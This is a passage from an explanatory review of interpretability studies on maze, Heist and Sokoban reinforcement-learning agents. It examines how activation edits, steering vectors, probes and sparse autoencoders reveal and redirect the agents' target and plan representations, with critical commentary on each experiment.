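The 40% figure would probably be below 100% even if the channels carried the cheese's position perfectly, because the new position sometimes calls for the same move as the old one and the agent sometimes ignores real cheese. When the copied activations came from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent headed for the top right in most examples.

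If these channels carried only the cheese's position, the 11% would be zero, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also affect behaviour weakly in some other way.

A second measure was less favourable. They calculated how much copying changed the action probabilities on average, over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
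|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But copying activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place had 70% as much effect as copying them from a maze with the cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues expected a larger difference. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence actions in general, and that the average may obscure large changes at a few important squares. The second explanation fits the results at decision squares, where the difference was much larger.

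They also found the 11 channels by eye, so they may have missed information spread across many channels. Trim and Grayston (2024) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the first layer of a network from the same set. No single channel there obviously responded to the cheese, but when they grouped positions by their activations in all 64 channels, they could pick out the cheese and the mouse that represents the agent. They tried the same method at the layer that contains channel 55, but the groups were hard to interpret.

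### Redirecting the agent with one activation

If later layers use channel 55 to find the cheese, writing a false position into it should send the agent to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they tuned by hand on one maze, and did not change the other 32,767 activations in the layer. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, even when the real cheese was elsewhere.

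To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. Since only one direct route leads to each square, they could calculate the probability that the agent would take each correct step. Their score for a route of t steps is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

P_path = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Taking the mean makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the 11 channels raised the average to 0.695.

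These scores are not success rates. Suppose a route has ten steps, and the agent takes nine of them with probability 0.95 but takes the correct turn at the only junction with probability 0.10. The route would score 0.76, even though the agent would usually go the wrong way. An agent that hesitates or briefly turns back can also reach its destination despite a low score. In a comment under the original post by Mini and colleagues, one of the researchers guessed, without measuring, that the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner of the largest mazes and about 14% for the bottom-right corner.

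The edits worked less well for squares further from the path between the agent's starting point in the bottom left and the top-right corner. At every distance, they still made the agent more likely to take the route to the target than without an edit. Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

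The network's route-finding may contain shortcuts suited to the corner, like the chess heuristics that are useless for a new objective. This could explain why the edits have a weaker effect far from the usual path. But the agent is also less likely to pursue real cheese that is far from the corner, so the edits may fail because the agent ignores cheese there, even if it could find the way.

The successful edits left the agent's navigation largely intact. It followed corridors to the new target without retraining, which is one sign that the network encodes the target separately from the skill of finding routes. Many of the target squares were outside the region where the agent had earned reward, but the unedited agent often goes to cheese outside that region too. An edit that imitates cheese can use this existing behaviour, so its success does not show that the network has a general-purpose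 representation of goals.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour with steering vectors, which alter the whole layer at once. Let A(m, c, x) be the layer's activations when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at c and the agent is at x. Let x₀ be the agent's starting square. The cheese vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese:

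V_cheese = A(m, c, x₀) − A(m, no cheese, x₀)

They then ran the network with edited activations at every step:

A′(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + αV_cheese

Subtracting the vector means setting α to −1. At the starting square, this is certain to work because it produces exactly the activations the network would have if the cheese were absent. Once the agent moves to other squares, the subtraction no longer exactly cancels the cheese's effect, so the edit was not guaranteed to work there.

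In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent substantially less likely to move towards the cheese at the decision square. It usually headed for the top right instead. Mini and colleagues report in the original post that adding random numbers of similar size made the agent's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector did not work merely by disrupting the network.

Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, describes a second vector. Another member of the team, Peli Grietzer, had noticed that the agent was more strongly drawn to the top right when a corridor led all the way into the corner. Turner therefore took a maze m, made a copy m′ with such a corridor, and calculated

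V_top-right = A(m′, c, x₀) − A(m, c, x₀)

The main text of the paper by Mini and colleagues reverses this subtraction, but its appendix uses Turner's order. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, even in some mazes where it had previously stopped short. Adding half the vector had a smaller effect in one maze, and adding 20 times the vector made the agent's moves nonsensical.

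Each vector worked in only one direction.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Almost none | The agent mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | The agent is more drawn to the corner | Almost none |

Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one position, which would explain the first row. Subtracting the vector would stop the network from detecting the cheese, and adding it would make no difference because the network has already detected cheese there.

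If this explanation is right, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place, and Mini and colleagues found that it did. The vector also worked when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but usually failed when the cheese was farther away. A vector that reduced the agent's desire for cheese in general should have worked wherever the cheese was.

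Turner could not explain why subtracting the top-right vector had no effect. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents how much priority it gives the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. But subtracting the vector should then lower it.

Grietzer's explanation could be extended to cover both rows. The two mazes used to compute the top-right vector differ in whether a corridor leads into the corner. Adding the vector might make the network respond as if there were a corridor, while subtracting it in a maze without one would remove nothing. One could test this by subtracting the vector in mazes that have the corridor, which should make the agent less likely to go to the corner.

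Turner found that a top-right vector from a small maze made the agent navigate competently to the centre of a larger maze, which fits this account. A small maze has padding around it in the input image, so its top-right corner is well inside the area that a larger maze covers. The vector seems to have represented a particular position in the image instead of a general preference for the top right.

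Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. The cheese vector also worked in the other versions of the agent that take detours to reach cheese, although the results were less clear in some.

### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The main objection to these experiments is that they may have changed what the agent believes rather than what it wants. A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. When someone moves the cheese, that belief should be the first thing to change.

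Editing channel 55 would redirect the agent in either case. Subtracting the cheese vector is also ambiguous, since removing the cheese from the picture would stop the agent from seeking it too. Mini and colleagues compared the two and found that they often led to identical behaviour. The agent behaved differently in a few mazes, so subtracting the vector is only approximately equivalent to hiding the cheese.

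Another commenter pointed out that subtracting the cheese vector from the input picture would erase the cheese, and expected subtraction to keep working in later layers as long as the network was mainly interpreting the picture. If it stopped working at some layer, that would suggest the network had started planning its moves by then. Repeating the experiment at every layer could therefore help locate where perception ends, although subtraction might also fail in later layers because their activations depend more on the agent's position.

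One of the researchers' two replies to the original objection was that the cheese-tracking channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has almost the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the agent only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel seems to trigger a slightly different computation that favours going to the cheese under particular conditions. This is some evidence that the network has several cheese-seeking mechanisms. It doesn't show that the channels contain anything more than the cheese's position, because different mechanisms could use the same information.

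The other reply was that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple computations, none of which looks like a desire on its own. The researcher who gave it used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean whatever part of the network draws the agent to a particular place, normally the cheese's location. Under that definition, changing the agent's representation of where the cheese is counts as changing its motivation.

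This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it leaves out a difference that matters for changing an agent's goal. A record of where the cheese is can represent the cheese as being somewhere else or absent, but not as bad. In the successor-feature example, changing one number in w made the agent avoid cheese, and nobody has shown that an edit to channel 55 can do the same.

The commenter also said that if a more capable agent makes complicated plans, it may be impossible to find a false belief that reliably makes it do something like put the red balls in the blue basket. The researcher agreed that this kind of editing was probably not a practical way to control a very advanced system, and said the main interest of the work was in how training forms motivations.

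The experiments give good evidence that the network has a partly separate record of where the cheese is, and that later layers use this record to choose a route. They don't show where the agent's standing preference for cheese is stored. It might be in the weights that take input from the cheese-tracking channels, but the experiments did not edit any weights.

An edit that changed the agent's target but left its record of the cheese's position intact would be better evidence that the goal is encoded separately. Such an edit is hard to recognise in the maze task because the agent uses the cheese's position for only one purpose. If the agent also had to avoid cheese at certain times, for example, researchers could check whether it still did so correctly after the edit.

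### Whether the agent has one goal or several

In a comment under the post by Mini and colleagues, Turner argues that this agent has no single goal compatible with its training. He is arguing against the view that training selects a goal that earns the maximum reward, and that other influences matter only for choosing between goals that do equally well.

That view works for the agent trained with n = 1. The cheese was always on the same square during training, so going to that square earned full reward, and the agent learned to go there. With n = 5, however, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. An agent that went to the region and stopped would often miss the cheese, so pursuing that goal would not have maximised reward. Going to the cheese would have, but the agent often ignores cheese outside the region.

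Turner concludes that the agent learned several goals, some of which would not have earned full reward on their own. It pursues the corner or the cheese depending on how closely the situation resembles those in which each was useful during training.

Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the view Turner criticises. The commenter argued that if training put reward first and used everything else only to break ties, networks would just memorise their training examples. This argument does not affect Turner's own account of the agent.

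A more serious reply is that an agent can be influenced by several features of a maze and still have a single goal, which might just be more complicated than "cheese" or "corner". Turner's team has suggested that the agent may gain some value at each step from being near the top-right corner and a fixed amount from sharing a square with the cheese, while valuing later gains less. In this model, the agent also doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would tend to go to cheese near itself or the corner, and would often ignore cheese elsewhere. The team doubted that a model like this would hold up in detail, but thought it was worth testing.

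Turner replies that one can nearly always invent a goal afterwards that fits an agent's behaviour, so theories should be judged by whether they predict the behaviour in advance. Turner had predicted that the agent would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the corner. This counts in favour of shard theory, but the prediction was general. An agent that turned back partway through a maze would be stronger evidence. Turner's team suspected that this agent's priorities shift mid-maze, but had only weak evidence.

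The mixture of goals may also come from the narrow training task. One critic predicted that if the cheese had sometimes been in the bottom-right corner during training, the agent would have learned to find cheese almost everywhere instead of becoming attracted to a second corner. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on larger regions reached the cheese more often, which is consistent with this prediction but doesn't test that case.

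Trim and Grayston provide some evidence that the agent's attraction to the corner is more than a habit of moving in certain directions. When they removed the cheese from a maze, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To test whether this was just a habit of going up, they built a maze where the agent could either go up or go left towards the corner. It went left with a probability of 96%. An agent that only followed a rule such as "go up or right" would not have gone left.

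They also tested whether the corner might be a subgoal that the agent visits on its way to the cheese. They put the agent in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The route to the cheese began to the left, but the agent moved left less than 10% of the time and down about half the time. This is evidence against the corner being a subgoal, but each of these tests used only one maze.

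Even if the agent has several drives, they could share one method of finding routes. The agent still navigates well to the corner after the cheese vector is subtracted, so the edit doesn't remove anything needed for finding routes in general. This doesn't show that the drives share a method, because an agent with a separate method for each drive would also navigate well to the corner if it couldn't see the cheese.

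### From positions to directions

In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley (2023) studied the last convolutional layer, near the end of the process that turns the positions of things in the maze into a move. Betley made two mazes that differed by a single piece of wall, so that the agent had to go up to reach the cheese in the first and right in the second. Channel 121 had much higher activations in the first maze. In further tests, a high total in this channel generally meant "go up", while a high total in channel 73 meant "go right".

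Betley then selected 25 × 25 mazes in which the agent was at a decision square and the activations in channel 121 added up to more than 30. The table gives the percentage of each outcome in 1,000 mazes with the cheese inside the training region and in 1,000 with it outside.

| Cheese position | Agent's move | The way to the cheese is up | The way to the corner is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | Up | 99.5 | 0.2 |
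| Inside the training region | Another way | 0 | 0.3 |
| Outside the training region | Up | 34.7 | 60.4 |
| Outside the training region | Another way | 4.4 | 0.5 |

When channel 121 was this active, the agent went up in about 95% of mazes, even with the cheese outside the training region. But in most of those mazes, going up led to the corner rather than the cheese. The later layers still responded to the channel as before, even though its activity no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was.

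The difference between the two sets of mazes is probably somewhat exaggerated. As Betley notes, the decision square tends to be nearer the cheese and the corner when the cheese is inside the training region, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

To test whether the channel causes the agent to go up, Betley set the channel's activations to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes (15 × 15 squares) with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent starts in the bottom left, so going up is less often useful in these mazes. The edited agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the original agent. Only the edited agent found the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original found it in 3.5%.

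This is good evidence that channel 121 influences the agent's moves, but it doesn't show that the edit gave the agent a better goal. An agent less inclined to go up should do better when the cheese is at the bottom of the maze, whatever its goal, and would probably do worse when the cheese is in the top left.

Betley suggests that the network contains many components that each push for a particular move. Some push towards the cheese and others towards the corner, and the final layers add up these pushes. A commenter pointed out that this is close to shard theory, and Betley agreed. Betley also guesses that the agent learned to go to the corner early in training and began to seek the cheese later, but that training stopped before it fully lost the earlier habit.

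The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which earlier layers choose between the cheese and the corner and channel 121 only passes on the first step of the chosen route. This would explain why the agent goes up almost every time the channel is very active. One could test the two explanations on decision squares where the cheese is up and the corner is to the right. If channels 121 and 73 were often both active there, the choice would still be open in the network's last convolutional layer. If only one was active, earlier layers would probably have made the choice.

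Under either account, this layer would not contain a replaceable goal. An experimenter who edited channels for "up" and "right" to send the agent to a new square would have to work out the route and change the edit at each turn. With channel 55, the experimenter only has to supply a position, and the rest of the network finds the route.

Trim and Grayston tentatively suggest how it does this. In the network's second convolutional layer, the activations associated with the agent's position seem to spread along the corridors leading away from it. They compare this to a flood fill, a method that explores a maze by spreading outwards from one square. If they are right, the network starts computing which squares each first move leads to long before the layer that contains channel 55. This computation might not depend on the destination, in which case it could help the agent reach either the cheese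 or the corner. They based the suggestion on visual inspection and did not test it by editing the activations.

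## Activation experiments on an agent with several targets

The maze agent only ever had to find cheese. With an agent that must find several kinds of object, researchers can also test whether the same channels represent the current target, whichever object it is.

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town studied an agent with several targets. The agent plays Heist, a maze game from Procgen, the collection of games that the cheese mazes also come from.

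### The game and the network

In Heist, the agent has to steal a gem that lies behind up to three locks. According to *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), the locks are blue, green and red, and each needs a key of its own colour. The agent has to open the locks in that order. *EnvGen* (2024), which also trained agents on Heist, reports that the game gives a score only for taking the gem, so the keys are useful only for reaching it. Wentworth's argument about subgoals applies to this kind of game.

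The network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze agent. Its design follows *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of a CoinRun agent. Fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. Each of their units takes input from the whole previous layer, so a unit's position no longer corresponds to a place in the maze. The thesis labels the convolutional layers conv1a to conv4a and the fully connected ones fc1 to fc3.

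The author trained the network with PPO for about 800 million steps, and it eventually mastered the game. Training used an unlimited supply of new levels because this small network did not learn the game from a fixed set.

To see how the agent chooses between targets, the author built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put a different object in each of the four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected keys they didn't need. The Heist agent seems to have learned to prefer the objects in the order blue key, green key, red key, gem, and it mostly keeps to this order even when there are no locks to open.

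### The same channels at different strengths

The first experiment used what the author calls parallel rollouts. The agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and walks to an object at the end of one arm. At every step, the author made four versions of the picture that differed only in the object (blue key, green key, red key or gem) and recorded the network's activations for each. The agent takes a single path, so any difference between the four sets of activations comes from the object.

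The author found that the same channels were active for all four objects, including blue keys and gems, but a channel's average activation was higher for some objects than for others. As the agent walked, the four averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a. The author concludes that the network encodes the target's identity in how strongly the channels are active, not in which channels are active.

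The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. All four records come from the same walk, so any part of a channel's activity that depends on the walls or the agent's position changes the same way in each. Suppose a channel's average goes 1, 2, 3, 4 as the agent walks, and a blue key adds 2 at every step. The record with the blue key is then 3, 4, 5, 6, and its correlation with the other three is exactly 1, even though the blue key is the only object that affects this channel.

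The differences between the records are more informative, since later layers could use them to tell the objects apart. But the objects differ in colour, so almost any colour-sensitive filter will respond to them with different strengths. Testing whether the network uses these differences in activation to choose a target requires changing them.

### Adding a constant to a whole layer

If the strength of the activations determines the target, making them all stronger or weaker should change it. The author returned to the cross maze and added the same number, called an offset, to every activation in a layer. The author tried a range of offsets in three of the layers, and the table gives some of the results.

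| Layer | Offset | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |
| conv1a | Best value for the gem | Gem in 50% |

The author also tried steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used, and found them far less effective than offsets. This may be because steering vectors in the cheese maze worked mainly for particular positions, while an offset is the same everywhere.

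Adding an offset comes closer to changing an agent's standing goal than any of the edits to the maze agent did. Each filter in a standard convolutional layer has a bias, a weight that it adds to its output at every position, so adding 4.8 to every activation in the layer has the same effect as adding 4.8 to every bias. In a layer with 32 channels, an engineer could therefore make the change permanent by altering 32 weights, without knowing where anything is in the maze. If this reliably produced an agent that prefers green keys to blue ones, it would be good evidence that a small part of the network sets the order of preference.

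The author varied each object's position within its arm, but the description of the experiment doesn't make clear whether the objects also swapped arms. If the green key was always in the same arm, the experiment couldn't distinguish an offset that gave the agent the goal of reaching the green key from one that just made it turn that way. Repeating the trials with the objects shuffled between arms would settle this.

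The agent usually still collected something after an offset, although it failed more often at the extremes. The author takes this as a sign that the agent could still navigate. But the cross maze is an easy test of navigation, since the agent only has to choose an arm and walk along it. The edits to channel 55 in the cheese maze were a harder test because the agent had to follow winding corridors to the new target.

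The effect of an offset is also hard to predict. The useful offset for the red key is negative in conv4a but positive in conv2a, and the author had to find the useful values by trial. In conv1a, the layer closest to the picture, an offset may work by changing the information about the objects' appearance that later layers receive. This could redirect the agent without changing its preferences, as could swapping the colour inputs of the two-key agent.

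### Negative activations as marks on a map

To explain why offsets work, the author followed the activations through whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, for example, it rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

Maps of the channel show strongly negative activations at the start, covering the maze corridors that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object's position rise to nearly zero, which produces the overall rise. The author calls this spatial gating.

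On this account, a positive offset makes the activations resemble those of a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The offset that sent the agent to the green key was 4.8, which is roughly the rise expected for one key. Channel 18 rises by 11.8 over an episode, or about 3.9 per key if the three keys contribute equally. This comparison is only approximate because other channels may rise by different amounts.

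But the account also predicts that larger positive offsets will send the agent to the red key, and still larger ones to the gem. In conv4a, it took a negative offset to send the agent to the red key, and no offset got it to the gem in more than about 3% of trials. The author is unsure why negative offsets have this effect and suggests that the signal may wrap around. The results in conv2a fit the prediction a little better, since the agent reached the gem more often at a slightly larger offset than the one that worked best for the red key.

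A more direct test of spatial gating used clamping, which means holding chosen activations at a fixed value. In the cross maze, the experiment clamped the activations to zero in the regions covering three of the arms. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm and took the green key there instead of the blue one. Clamping redirected the agent in 100% of these tests.

The author describes the negative activations in two ways, as marking regions that the agent still needs to visit and as suppressing objectives until their turn comes. If they suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have drawn the agent toward it. The agent stayed away, which fits the first description and counts against the second.

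Clamping activations to zero is also a more natural edit than adding a large offset, because activations in normal play are already near zero in regions the agent has finished with. The overall pattern is still unusual, since the object would normally have disappeared from the picture too.

The author then shuffled the objects between the arms. The agent avoided the clamped regions whichever objects they contained, so clamping makes the agent avoid places, not kinds of object. To find out which channels mattered, the author started with all 32 and removed them one at a time, keeping only those needed for the edit to work every time. This left 13 channels, and leaving out just one reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

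These 13 channels are good evidence that the network has a map of where to go that researchers can edit, but the map is less flexible than a place for storing a target. An experimenter can rule out regions until one remains, but clamping channels to zero doesn't make a region more attractive or make the agent look for green keys wherever they are. It is also unclear whether the edit changes a preference or a belief, because an agent that had failed to notice the objects in three arms would also go to the fourth.

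### Target first, direction second

The author next used linear probes to find out what each layer encodes. One set was trained to predict which object was the current target, and another to predict which direction the agent should move.

| Accuracy (%) | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
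| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The probes decoded the target most accurately from conv3a and the direction most accurately from fc2. The author infers that the convolutional layers identify the goal and the fully connected layers then turn it into a movement. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers redirect the agent without impairing its ability to walk, since they change the target before the fully connected layers compute a movement toward it.

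If this is right, the network represents its current target in early layers and works out the route in later ones. An engineer could then redirect the agent by changing the target in an early layer, without changing the later ones. The results only partly support this reading.

The probes' accuracy for direction is already 63.6% in conv3a, where their accuracy for the target peaks. Accuracy for direction then falls to 51.7% before peaking in fc2, only 3.7 percentage points above its conv3a level. Even in fc2, the probes predict the target more accurately than the direction, so direction does not replace the target. The table shows most clearly that information about the target declines after the convolutional layers.

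The gating results also fit poorly with a strict division into two stages. The negative activations in conv4a follow the corridors of the maze, so the network has already combined the objects' positions with the layout of the walls by that layer. This looks like part of finding a route. A linear probe could miss it, because a map of the corridors may have to pass through further layers before a weighted sum can recover the next step.

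The lowest figures in the table are probably unreliable. In conv1a, the probe for the target did no better than guessing. Yet the author found individual channels in that layer that detect particular objects with more than 90% accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. Detecting an object may be easier than identifying the target, but a probe with access to all these channels should still have beaten guessing. The author attributes the result to conv1a holding these signals in separate channels, which conv2a then combines into a form that a linear probe can read. But a linear probe can combine separate channels itself, so it seems more likely that this probe failed to learn.

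The author says that information about both target and direction collapses in fc3 as the network compresses it into action probabilities and a value estimate. But if a layer's output gives the probability of each action, the agent's next move should be very easy to read from it. Either the probe failed here too, or "direction" meant something other than the agent's next move. This figure is therefore not good evidence that information about the target is gone by the output.

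### Current target or stage of the game

The main problem with the probe results is that the order of the keys never changes. The target is the blue key if it is still in the maze, and the green key if the blue key has gone and the green one remains. The keys visible in the picture therefore determine the current target. A probe with 99.3% accuracy may have found a representation of the target, or only a record of which keys are left.

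A second probe, trained on the raw observation, would help tell which. *Searching for Goals* compares its probes for a Craftax agent with baseline probes, but the author's summary of the Heist thesis includes no such comparison.

Even a poor result for the probe on the picture would be hard to interpret. The keys can be anywhere, and the wall and background colours vary between levels, so a weighted sum of pixels may not show whether a blue key is present. A convolutional layer would help by detecting keys wherever they are. The network's advantage might then come from recognising objects, which an agent needs to do whether or not it represents a target.

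The cross maze is a better test because the agent's target can differ from the one that matches the stage. All the keys are still present, so the picture always corresponds to the first stage, but an offset of +4.8 in conv4a usually sends the agent to the green key. A researcher could train a probe on fc1 during ordinary games and then apply it in these trials. If the probe still gave the blue key as the target, it would have learned to detect which keys were left. If it gave the green key, fc1 would contain something that follows the agent's choice, although the offset might also have altered the network's record of the stage. Trials without an offset in which the agent passes over the blue key would avoid this problem, but they make up only about 7% of the total, so the researcher would need to run many trials to collect enough of them.

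Training the network on levels where the order of the locks varies and is shown in the picture would be better still. The correct target would then differ between levels even when the same keys remained, so the network could not rely on a fixed list of stages. It would have to compute which key came next, and researchers could look for the result.

The fixed order also limits what the offsets can show about new goals. All four objects were useful in training, so the agent already had some way of approaching each one. Sending it to the red key while the blue key is still there is new behaviour, but the agent may be using what it learned to do at a later stage. Sending it to a kind of object it had never needed would be much stronger evidence of a general place for goals, but none of these edits did so.

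### Whether the channels are really shared

A channel that responds to four objects might not use a common code for them. Neural networks often have more features to represent than channels, so each channel can help represent several unrelated things, which is known as polysemanticity. The Heist network might have a separate detector for each object, and these detectors might only appear to be shared because they are spread over the same channels.

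The author tested this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to encode a layer's activations as a larger set of features, called latents, and then reconstruct the original activations from them. Only a few latents should be active at once. If a layer contains separate detectors that overlap in the same channels, a sparse autoencoder should be able to represent each with its own latent.

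The author trained five autoencoders on conv3a and five on conv4a, each with four times as many latents as the layer has channels. When the reconstructed activations replaced the originals, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a, so the reconstructions lost very little that mattered to performance.

The author then compared channels with latents in a maze that forks towards all four objects. In each trial, the author set one channel or latent to a chosen value at a single position and recorded which object the agent pursued. Within a single channel, different ranges of values sent the agent to different objects. The latents behaved similarly, and there was no separate latent for each object. The author concludes that the network encodes the objects by activation strength.

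This makes hidden, separate detectors less likely but does not rule them out. An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly by largely copying its channels, especially if the pressure towards sparsity is weak. Its latents would then look like the channels regardless of how the layer encoded information. Most of the successful edits in the fork maze also needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. As the author acknowledges, these edits show something about the structure of the weights, not how the network normally picks a target.

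The author contrasts these shared channels with the dedicated cheese-tracking channels in the single-target maze, and suggests that networks may represent goals differently when they have several. This is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because cheese is the only target in that maze. A general target channel would track the cheese there just as a dedicated cheese channel would, so channel 55 could be either.

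The two networks also differ in ways unrelated to the number of targets. The Heist network has a third as many convolutional layers, and the layer used for the clamping test has 32 channels, compared with 128 in the layer that contains channel 55. A small network may have to share channels because it has few of them. But the Heist network's first layer contains dedicated detectors, so whether the channels look shared depends partly on the layer examined. Training the small network on the cheese maze and the large one on Heist would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the network's design.

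Most of the Heist results come from one of 60 copies of the network saved during training. Spatial gating appears in other copies too, but the roles of individual channels drift as training goes on. The 13 channels that were enough for clamping in one copy may therefore not be the right ones in another, even though the network still marks the places the agent has yet to visit.

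## Studies of agents that learned to plan

Researchers know little about how the cheese and Heist agents find their routes, so it is hard to tell whether an edit changed a goal or only information used to pursue it. An agent that plans may be easier to interpret. Planning means working out possible sequences of actions and choosing among them by their expected consequences. A network that does this needs some way to rank possible futures, and that ranking would be a natural place for a separate goal. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a learned search depends on finding such a place.

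The best-understood example is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve.

### A planner that nobody designed

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the original version of this agent on 900,000 levels. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for each step. Its design includes no model of the game's rules and no search procedure.

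Unlike the maze agents, the network has a memory, because it carries some activations over from one step to the next. These activations form grids that match the board, with 32 channels in each of three layers. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the agent's behaviour. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate possible futures. Guez's agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers gave it extra time to compute by making it do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, whereas a lookup table would not improve from seeing the same picture again.

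This shows that the agent behaves like a planner, but a good set of learned heuristics might behave similarly.

### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent and looked for a plan inside it. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

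The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. If the network represents both, researchers can draw its plan as arrows on the board. Neither is visible in the picture, unlike the position of the cheese.

The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw observation, and they needed only the 32 activations at the square being probed. Adding the neighbouring squares barely improved these probes, though it greatly improved the ones that used the observation. The network therefore seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

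In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on another copy of the agent, using harder levels. They report F1 scores, which combine how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right. A perfect probe scores 100. Their probe for box directions scored 86.4, and their probe for the direction in which the agent will leave a square scored 72.3. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

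The plan also improves with extra computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, and the probes' predictions became more accurate over those rounds. They also tested copies of the network saved during training. How well the probes could read a copy's plan correlated with how many more levels that copy solved with extra computation than without it.

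The agent sometimes gains this time by walking in a circle before it touches a box, even though each step reduces its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared and its success rate rose by 4.7%.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square along the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction they wanted. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with vectors from untrained probes.

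| Layer edited | Agent's route (%) | Control (%) | Box's route (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The control results varied widely between random vectors, so some of these vectors diverted the agent from the short route even though they carried no information about directions. The trained vectors still worked much more often, which is good evidence that the agent follows the plan the probes decode.

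These levels were handmade and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise editing method on hard levels from a standard collection. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously making the level unsolvable. Edits that would have trapped a box often failed. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually replaced the inferior plan with a better one.

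One would expect this if the edits changed the plan but left intact whatever makes the network favour some plans over others. The researchers also raise a more mundane explanation. They edited only one square at a time, so the activations at other squares still held the old plan and may have restored it.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the agent's planning method from its weights. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so no probe is needed to read it. A high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels of this kind.

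If a box is in the first column of an empty row and a target is in the fifth, the plan is complete when the "right" channel is active in columns one to four. Weights that respond to boxes activate the first column, and weights that respond to targets activate the fourth, since a box pushed right from there lands on the target. Other weights then extend each activation into a chain, one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the chains meet. Separate weights let a chain turn a corner, but they are weaker, so a chain turns mainly when it can't go straight on.

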